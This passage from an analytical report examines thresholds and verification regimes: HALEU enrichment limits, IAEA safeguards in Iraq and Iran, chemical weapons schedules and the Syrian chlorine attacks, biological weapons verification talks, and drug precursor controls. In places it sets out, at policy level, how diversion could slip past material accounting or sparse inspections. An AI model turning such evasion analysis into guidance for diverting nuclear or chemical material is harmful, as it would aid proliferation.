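The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were supposed to produce the review. In January 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, said it was finalising plans to commission a report and that its own studies of HALEU's risks were largely classified. As of early December 2026, the National Academies do not appear to have published the review.

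In January 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded General Matter and American Centrifuge Operating $900 million each to develop HALEU production. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reports that General Matter has started preparing a site, although it does not plan to apply for permission to make HALEU until 2027. Future demand is uncertain because many of the reactors that would use the fuel are still at the planning or application stage. But each new plant or reactor design built around 19.75 per cent fuel will make a lower limit more expensive to adopt.

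In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed stronger protection for Category II material, which includes HALEU, but kept the 20 per cent line. Companies holding such material would have to detect a theft promptly, whereas the existing standard, from 1979, requires early detection. They would also have to delay any large theft. The NRC said that studies after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had found weaknesses in the old rules. It had then ordered extra security for fuel plants with Category I or III material, but no fuel plant held Category II material at the time.

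This would give Kemp and colleagues part of what they wanted, but it falls short of Category I. The new standard would generally not cover HALEU inside the protected area of a power reactor, where reactor security rules apply instead. The NRC considers those rules stricter, but the same proposal would loosen them, for example by dropping the minimum of ten armed responders at each site. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that employs Kemp's co-author Edwin Lyman, criticised the proposal as a whole, but its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the HALEU provision a "bright spot".

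Public comment closed on 27 July. The rule was probably still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described another measure as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

### What a threshold can do when risk is continuous

The 20 per cent limit has come to serve several purposes, some better than others. It works well as a warning threshold. If a country says it is making fuel for ordinary power stations and inspectors find uranium enriched to 25 per cent, the country has to explain the discrepancy, whatever the lowest enrichment usable in a weapon is. A warning threshold should be widely known, and few lawful users should have reason to cross it. The 20 per cent limit has mostly met both conditions since research reactors began to switch away from highly enriched uranium.

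The limit is a much less reliable guarantee that material below it is safe. The risk rises with both enrichment and amount, but the limit restricts only enrichment. Reactor designers have good reasons to use fuel enriched right up to the limit, so it also encourages them to use the riskiest material that still counts as low-enriched uranium.

Regulators could keep 20 per cent as the warning level and use other thresholds to decide how well companies must guard their fuel. Security requirements could rise in steps with the fuel's enrichment and amount, much as Hafstad proposed for exports. Companies could still build reactors that need 19.75 per cent fuel, but would have to pay for better security. This would do little to stop a government that decided to use its own fuel for a weapon, and the history of Hafstad's cap suggests that a limit on amounts is hard to maintain once popular reactors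 exceed it.

With a limit of 10 per cent, uranium enriched to the limit would still need 19 per cent of the total enrichment work to reach weapon grade, compared with 11 per cent at the present limit. The same plant would therefore take about 80 per cent longer to finish. That extra warning time might not justify giving up fast reactors that run on uranium. The case for a lower limit would be much stronger if HALEU can be used in a weapon without further enrichment, and the classified evidence might show whether it can.

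## How do nuclear inspectors tell peaceful activity from weapons work?

Nuclear inspectors work largely like auditors. They compare the uranium and plutonium a country declares with what they can count, weigh and sample, and they ask for an explanation if some is missing. The IAEA calls this system of accounting, monitoring and inspection "safeguards".

The legal basis for most nuclear inspections is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (IAEA, 2022).

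The treaty allows a country to enrich uranium and to reprocess used reactor fuel, which means chemically separating out the plutonium, as long as it declares the work and lets inspectors check it. Either process can produce material for a bomb. The treaty forbids diversion, which means taking nuclear material out of declared peaceful use. The standard safeguards agreement covers diversion "for purposes unknown" as well as diversion to weapons, so inspectors only have to show that they cannot account for a country's material, not what the country intended to do with it.

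### How much and how soon

The IAEA plans inspections around how much missing material would matter and how quickly inspectors should notice the loss. It calls this amount a significant quantity, which its glossary defines as roughly how much material might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

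Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed to build a bomb, though people often think it is. The US Department of Energy, for example, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about who might be building the weapon. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often. Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded, so any change would start a political argument among its members.

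The table gives the agency's detection goals and its estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. Both come from *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The estimates assume the country has already built the necessary facilities and tested the other parts of the weapon.

| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
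|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| LEU | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency may accept longer detection times in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

Cochran objects that the one-month goal is too long to catch a well-prepared country before it has made the bomb parts. He estimates that in 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff must write a report and its Board of Governors must consider it before the UN Security Council can act. The objection is persuasive for plutonium and HEU. For LEU there may be months to respond, which is one reason enrichment level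 matters even though the treaty doesn't limit it.

The inspection rules change abruptly at 20 per cent enrichment. For example, 380 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent, the level many advanced reactor designers want, contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. That counts as one significant quantity, and inspectors aim to detect any diversion within a year. At 20 per cent enrichment, the same amount of uranium-235 would count as three significant quantities, and inspectors would aim to detect diversion within a month.

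### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards start with a country's declaration to the IAEA, which includes design information for each nuclear facility and regular reports on the material there. The original rules normally required design information for a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A later version, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the government decides to build.

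Inspectors then check the reports with a material balance. They add the material a plant received to what it held at the start of the period, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what they find at the end. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. It should have 600 kilograms left. If a stocktake finds only 560, then 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities, are missing.

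Somebody may have taken the plutonium, but some of it also sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. If the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent of the 8 tonnes that pass through the plant, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, are in doubt. Measurement error alone could therefore explain the missing 40 kilograms. These figures are realistic, since Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material they process. He calculates that a country with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

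The uncertainty makes it hard to know when to raise an alarm. Suppose the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, and the IAEA is willing to accept a false alarm at a plant one year in 20. It would then raise an alarm when about 130 kilograms seemed to be missing. A diverter would have to take about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 95 per cent. The agency could catch smaller diversions by lowering the threshold, but it would raise more false alarms.

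More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. In one month the same plant handles about 670 kilograms, and a 1 per cent error is less than one significant quantity. But someone could divert a few kilograms each month. If the instruments always err in the same direction, the monthly errors add up to 80 kilograms over the year.

Accounting works much better for objects that inspectors can count than for material they have to measure. Fuel for most power reactors comes in large assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can check whether each one is there. At plants that handle powders and liquids, inspectors pick containers at random to weigh and measure, and send small samples to a laboratory.

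Seals and cameras cover part of the remaining gap. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. If neither shows a problem, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. Seals and cameras make it harder to remove plutonium unseen, though they don't make measurements of it more precise. In the example, good coverage of the exits would make it less likely that the missing 40 kilograms had left the plant. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors may have to measure everything again.

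Enrichment plants need another check, because a plant could secretly enrich uranium further than its operator declares. Since the mid-1990s inspectors have wiped surfaces in these plants and analysed the particles they collect. Some particles almost always escape from the equipment, and the analysis is precise enough to show how enriched they are, as it did at Iran's Fordo plant. Inspectors also visit the centrifuge halls at short notice. Six countries with an interest in centrifuges worked out this arrangement in the early 1980s, balancing surprise against operators' wish to protect their designs.

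The safeguards specialist Marvin Miller, quoted by Cochran, described a gap in these checks. Particle analysis can reveal uranium that is too highly enriched, but not extra uranium at a permitted enrichment level. An operator could understate a plant's capacity, wait for the inspectors to finish their monthly visit, and feed in undeclared uranium. The extra low-enriched uranium could then go to a small secret plant, which would need to do far less enrichment than if it started with natural uranium.

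The IAEA draws a conclusion about each country every year. For 2024, it reached full conclusions for 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards, after more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). If the agency finds that a country has broken its agreement, the Board of Governors can report it to the Security Council.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

All of these checks start from what a country declares, so they can miss what it hides, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not entered.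 Iraq had accounted accurately for the material it declared but had left out most of its weapons work.

Iraq also planned to break the rules on declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract HEU from its inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could stop it. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Cochran later described this danger, that inspectors might raise the alarm too late to prevent a bomb.

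Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its basic agreement with the IAEA. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the protocol widens inspectors' access to information and sites, so that they can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. For example, a country has to report on its uranium mines and on workshops that make centrifuge parts, even if they hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can usually visit such places at 24 hours' notice.

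Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 137 of the world's 188 states without nuclear arms had both a basic agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the basic agreement, and four had neither. Some countries sign a protocol but do not bring it into force. Algeria signed one in February 2018, but IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* listed no date of entry into force at the end of 2024.

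Even with a protocol, inspectors need some idea of where to look. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent each year would fill about 500 square metres, roughly the area of two tennis courts. It would probably use less than 100 kilowatts and release very little uranium into the air. The protocol gives the agency more chances to find such a plant, because a country would have to hide its suppliers and workshops as well as the building.

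### Iran since June 2025

Iran stopped applying both its Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 in February 2021. It also ended inspectors' access to the workshops where it made and tested centrifuges. The IAEA kept measuring Iran's declared uranium but could no longer say how many centrifuges the country had.

The last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock enriched to up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. If the whole stock was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is why Iran is often said to have had enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

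The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to the uranium. In February 2026 the agency and Western governments believed most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. That month the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the material. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

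Isfahan may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex. If they are right, the plant, whose condition is unknown, may be close to uranium that Iran has already taken through about 97 per cent of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Under modified Code 3.1, the agency would have received the plant's design information as soon as Iran decided to build it.

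Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections in September 2025, but Iran declared it void that November. A year later Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

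That last complaint complicates Vaynman and Volpe's view that states can tolerate nuclear inspections because inspections reveal little about anything else. If a country expects air strikes, the location of its uranium is itself a military secret, and an accurate declaration could help an enemy choose targets. Iran therefore has a security reason to withhold that information, though it may also want to hide other things.

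The danger of attack does not fully excuse Iran's refusal to give inspectors full access. The IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect, yet in June 2026 it reported that it had recently had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power station. Murphy reports that Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the IAEA's board in November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites either. Iran's president offered in September to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, so the refusal also seems to be a bargaining position.

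### Did the line fail?

One reading of these events is that the line between permitted and prohibited activity was in the wrong place. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It built up most of the stock openly, while inspectors were measuring it, so this did not count as diversion. When inspectors lost access, Iran was much closer to a bomb than if it had enriched uranium only to the level used in power stations. Governments had foreseen this problem. The Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and a 2015 deal limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent but later collapsed.

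The other reading is that safeguards gave warning and governments failed to respond effectively. Inspectors had verified 98 per cent of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. They had also found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, the Board of Governors ruled that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material.

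The board took another 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council, voting to do so on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) called new sanctions unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the referral, can veto them. After the previous referral, in 2006, a united council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), but Iran still did not comply quickly.

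An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks may explain part of the inspectors' loss of access since June 2025, but not the IAEA board's first finding, which came before the bombing and concerned failures since 2019.

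For the declared uranium, the second reading fits the evidence better. Governments knew how much Iran had and how enriched it was, but disagreed about what to do. The alarm over undeclared work came much more slowly. Western officials suspect that the traces came from a secret weapons programme that Iran ran until 2003, more than 20 years before the board's finding. Since the bombing, inspectors have had little information on which to base a new alarm. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the November 2026 report stated that the agency was "not able to conclude" that there had been no diversion. That warning reflects missing information and is not evidence that Iran has moved the uranium into a weapons programme.

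Still, the first reading identifies a real weakness. An alarm is useful only if there is time to respond, and a rule against diversion does not preserve that time while a country enriches uranium openly. A cap on enrichment would preserve more of it, with a fairly small burden on lawful users. The reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so a 5 per cent cap would not have affected its fuel. Iran's research reactor in Tehran uses 20 per cent fuel, which Iran would have had to import under such a cap.

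## Can a treaty ban a purpose when it cannot ban the chemical?

Ordinary factories use toxic chemicals every day, whereas hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs enriched uranium. Armies used phosgene and chlorine as weapons in the First World War. Manufacturers now use phosgene to make plastics, and chlorine disinfects drinking water. The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, could not outlaw such substances, or many of the precursors used to make other chemicals, without shutting down much of the chemical industry. They instead defined the banned weapons by their purpose, and drew up separate lists of chemicals so that inspectors would know where to look. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

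### A weapon defined by its purpose

Under the treaty's definition, published by the OPCW, every toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel.

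The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. The definition therefore covers compounds invented after the negotiators wrote it. It also means that the same substance can be lawful or unlawful depending on who uses it and why. For example, police may use tear gas against rioters, but the Convention forbids armies from using it as a method of warfare.

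In principle this rule bans almost no legitimate uses, because a plastics company can go on using phosgene. But intent is hard to prove. The condition on quantities helps, much as an Illinois jury can infer intent to sell from the amount of cocaine. A government with 50 tonnes of nerve agent could not credibly claim to be researching antidotes. However, a large stock of chlorine is not evidence of intent to make weapons, because a country's waterworks and factories may need thousands of tonnes.

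The definition separately covers munitions and devices designed to harm people with toxic chemicals. These are easier to judge than the chemicals themselves, because a shell built to spread poison gas has no civilian use.

### Three lists for the inspectors

The treaty's three lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by their danger as weapons and their civilian use. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons or a high potential to become weapons, and that have little or no other use. It includes nerve agents such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, may also have served as weapons, but industry may make them on a large scale.

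The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, where they affect the fewest lawful users. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Even here the drafters had to allow for harmless work. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it. Governments also waived the 30 days' advance notice for international transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, for medical diagnosis.

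The table shows how the rules loosen as civilian use grows. The Schedule 2 thresholds are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the notice periods are in the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for businesses.

| Chemicals | A site must declare | Inspections apply | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
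| Schedule 1 | Nearly all production | At any declared facility | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes a year (30 tonnes for some) | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

The last row covers plants that make ordinary carbon-based chemicals, because their equipment could also make weapons.

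At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors examine records to check that nobody has diverted the declared chemical, and take samples to look for undeclared ones. Inspections at Schedule 3 sites are much lighter and, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, aim particularly to confirm that the plant has no Schedule 1 chemicals. Companies report their Schedule 3 output only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so inspectors could not calculate the kind of material balance that nuclear inspectors use. A company that buys a Schedule 3 chemical but makes none does not have to declare a Schedule 3 site.

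Inspections are also rare. The treaty allows at most 20 a year in each country for the last two rows of the table combined, and fewer if the country has few sites. In a country with 1,000 such sites, each would be inspected about once every 50 years on average. This keeps the burden on industry low, but a cheat with a plant covered by those rows has little to fear from routine inspection.

### Chlorine in Syria

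Chlorine is on none of the schedules. It seems to qualify for Schedule 3, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in large quantities. The rules for unlisted organic chemicals don't apply to it either, because it contains no carbon. But listing it would probably have achieved little, because an attacker needs only a few cylinders and Schedule 3 inspections cover only plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year.

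Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up the chemical weapons it had declared. Its forces then turned to chlorine. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine barrel bombs from aircraft in April 2014 and March 2015, according to the Arms Control Association. After Russia blocked the renewal of that investigation in 2017, OPCW members voted to set up their own team to identify attackers.

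The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), examines an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on a cave system near a hospital. The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more.

The cylinder was an industrial product engraved with chlorine's chemical formula (OPCW, 2022). In a correction to the 2026 report, the OPCW cautioned that such cylinders are intended for multiple uses. The frame around this one was much better evidence of purpose, because it had three fins, which a waterworks would not need. Someone had strapped the cylinder into this improvised steel cradle, which made it easier to handle and steadied its fall.

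The investigators still had to work out who had dropped the cylinder. They calculated from the damage that it had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second. To reach that speed, it would have had to fall from a helicopter more than 550 metres up, and the team knew of no case in which opposition forces had flown manned aircraft. Satellite images and witness accounts pointed to Hama airbase. But the base's flight records showed no matching flight, and the team could not authenticate recordings of the pilot's alleged radio messages. Experts told the team that the Syrian forces might well have left a chemical mission out of their records.

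Syria's government denied such attacks at the time. In a letter published by the United Nations (2016), it said it did not need chlorine weapons. The OPCW team found nothing concrete to support the former government's position on Kafr Zeita.

After the attack, purpose was easy to determine, because dropping chlorine on a town has no peaceful purpose. The team needed its 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files mainly to establish what had fallen and who was responsible. Before the attack, the purpose test was almost useless to inspectors, because chlorine in a Syrian warehouse looked the same whether it was meant for a water plant or a helicopter. That left very little time for anyone to notice and respond.

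The report appeared more than nine years after the attack. Syria gave the team full access to the country only after President Assad fled in December 2024. The joint investigation and the OPCW team have together attributed at least seven chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces, the latest in 2018, so the ban did not stop them. But it did prevent Syria from using the defence that chlorine was not on a list, and in April 2021 OPCW members suspended the country's voting rights.

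Syria had also hidden chemical weapons of a more conventional kind. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs in the first such work since 2014. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article for the Syrian state news agency, reports that the country is destroying weapons that the old government never declared. Chemical inspectors in Syria had the same trouble with undeclared weapons work as nuclear inspectors had in Iraq.

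To address this, the treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member country, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. The UK government guide says no country had requested one when it was written. In Syria, governments relied on special investigations instead.

### Poisons that are not on a list

Chemists can also develop agents that a list does not cover. In March 2018, a poisoner in Salisbury, England, attacked the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. Skripal survived, but the poison later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (2026) holds Russia responsible, which Russia denies. No schedule listed Novichok agents in 2018, so the one-tonne limit and the other Schedule 1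 rules did not apply, but the purpose test still made it illegal to poison someone with one.

In November 2019 OPCW members changed the schedules for the first time. They accepted one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia, which together added Novichok agents and some other nerve agents to Schedule 1. The changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. OPCW (2020) explained to governments that the existing Schedule 1 declaration rules would apply to the new entries from that date.

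The new list was out of date within three months. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) reports that the substance in Navalny's blood resembled the newly listed agents, but the OPCW noted that it was not itself on the schedules.

Drafters can narrow this sort of gap by listing whole families of chemicals. Some entries name a basic structure and a range of variations, so every combination counts as listed, even if nobody has ever made it. But chemists can still make compounds outside the family, and adding an entry makes the structure of a dangerous compound public. Controls on the ingredients of illegal drugs face a similar problem, and many more people try to get around them.

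Navalny survived the poisoning but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later five European governments accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine, a South American frog poison that is not on the schedules either. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia called the accusation absurd and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention. That argument is weak, because the treaty defines a toxic chemical by its effects, and the annex that contains the schedules states that they do not define chemical weapons. In Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, the former OPCW official Marc-Michael Blum agrees that any toxic chemical can fall under the Convention. Someone would still have to prove that Russia made or used the poison in order to kill.

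### A purpose test without inspectors

Epibatidine is also a toxin, so the Biological Weapons Convention covers it. That treaty, in force since 1975, has a purpose test much like the chemical one. It bans biological agents and toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. But it has no schedules and no organisation to check compliance. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) argues that this is why the five governments took their case to the OPCW, although they accused Russia of breaking both treaties.

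A country that suspects a violation of the biological treaty can ask for voluntary consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the other permanent members have a veto. Russia complained there about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected the complaint. Without an independent body to establish the facts, a purpose test tends to leave each government with its own version of what the other intended.

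The condition on quantities is also less useful in biology. A stock of nerve agent has to be large to matter in a war, but a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock. An inspector who found a few vials would learn little about how much a laboratory could produce later, or for what purpose.

Governments tried to add inspections in talks that began in 1995. The draft protocol would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that visits would be unlikely to catch cheating but could expose secrets from the country's biodefence programme and drug companies. If both objections were right, changing the number of visits could not have resolved them, because adding visits to catch more cheating would also have exposed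 more secrets. Supporters replied that visits could make cheating riskier even if they were not certain to catch it.

The talks also faced opposition from the biotechnology industry and a dispute over export controls, which some developing countries saw as a barrier to peaceful trade. But the talks worked by consensus, so the American decision was enough to end them.

Governments put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By the end of the group's ninth session, in August 2026, the convention's support staff had marked 93.5 per cent of the draft report green or yellow, with green for agreed text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The Italian ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".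 The group's last session before its mandate expires is scheduled for 7–11 December, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026).

Even if the negotiations succeeded, the treaty would still be a long way from having inspectors. The draft would create two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. Its passages on verification, which delegates had almost finished by August, mostly settle what future talks on the subject may cover.

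## What happens when the ingredients of illegal drugs are controlled?

Controls on the ingredients of illegal drugs can cause shortages, but drug makers usually find another supplier or ingredient. Drug regulators, like chemical weapons inspectors, work from lists of chemicals that ordinary industry also needs, but drug makers can make money every day by evading the lists.

The ingredients of illegal drugs are called precursors, and some also have legal uses. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and a starting material for methamphetamine. Acetic anhydride is used to make plastics and medicines as well as heroin, and potassium permanganate is used to clean drinking water and to produce cocaine.

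### Lists, licences and notices

A 1988 United Nations convention sets international rules for two lists of chemicals, Table I and Table II, with tighter rules for Table I. Governments must monitor the companies that make and trade listed chemicals, usually by licensing them and requiring sales records. If an importing government has asked to be notified of Table I shipments, the exporting government must notify it before each one leaves. Officials in the importing country can then check that the buyer exists and plausibly needs the chemical.

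A case from 1994 shows why this is useful. US customs inspectors at Dallas–Fort Worth airport seized two bulk shipments of ephedrine, another methamphetamine precursor, on their way to Mexican companies that did not exist. One weighed 3.4 tonnes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, investigators could not identify the foreign suppliers of such shipments because Mexico had no chemical control laws.

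Governments now notify each other of planned shipments through an online system run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors how countries apply the drug treaties. UN News (2026) reports that more than 190 countries and territories used the system in 2025 to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments. In March 2025, a notice helped officials stop 3 tonnes of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control only the previous December. The United Nations estimates that this amount could have been used to make between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl.

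The INCB also keeps a watch list of unlisted chemicals that makers of illegal drugs use or might turn to. Companies and governments cooperate on these voluntarily. INCB slides from July 2025 describe "extended definitions" on the list, which cover close chemical relatives of the substances it names.

An outright ban on precursors would be simpler to enforce but much more expensive, because it would stop all the lawful trade that a notice only delays. The pharmaceutical industry uses so much ephedrine and pseudoephedrine that both are cheap and easy to obtain (Petruželka and Barták, 2020, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*).

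### The shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the drug market and public health before and after. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

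The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, arrests and admissions came close to their old levels within 18 months.

A change in one market after an event may have some other cause. Hospital admissions for cocaine, heroin and marijuana did not fall at the same time, so a general change in drug use or hospital practice is an unlikely explanation. But the government was also restricting the supply of precursors in other ways. For example, a federal law restricting sales of ephedrine tablets took effect in the same year.

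Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies and counted the law and the two closures as separate successes. Purity fell by 68 percentage points in a study of the law and by 70 in the study of the closures, and hospital admissions in California fell by 48 and 50 per cent. These estimates are so similar that both studies may well have measured the same collapse. The Department of Justice also concluded that companies selling ephedrine tablets were not the main source for Mexican trafficking organisations, which were moving large quantities of powder. It is therefore safer to attribute the collapse to the whole campaign against suppliers than to the two closures alone.

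Any of these measures could disrupt the methamphetamine supply so much because few companies made ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Both require a complex industrial process, and only nine factories in the world made them, according to an *Oregonian* investigation summarised in Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to the small number of manufacturers, and doubted that it would be easy to repeat with cocaine or heroin.

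### Limits on cold medicines

After each federal law controlling methamphetamine ingredients, American producers switched to a source that the law did not regulate. A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine powder but not tablets. A 1993 law added ephedrine tablets. In 1996 Congress restricted larger sales of pseudoephedrine products but exempted blister packs, the foil-backed sheets in which shops often sell cold tablets. It kept the exemption when it lowered the sales threshold in 2000. Many small laboratories ended up buying ordinary cold medicine.

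Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted those sales too. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most required customers to show identification, and 24 required shops to record customers' names. A national law imposed similar rules in 2006.

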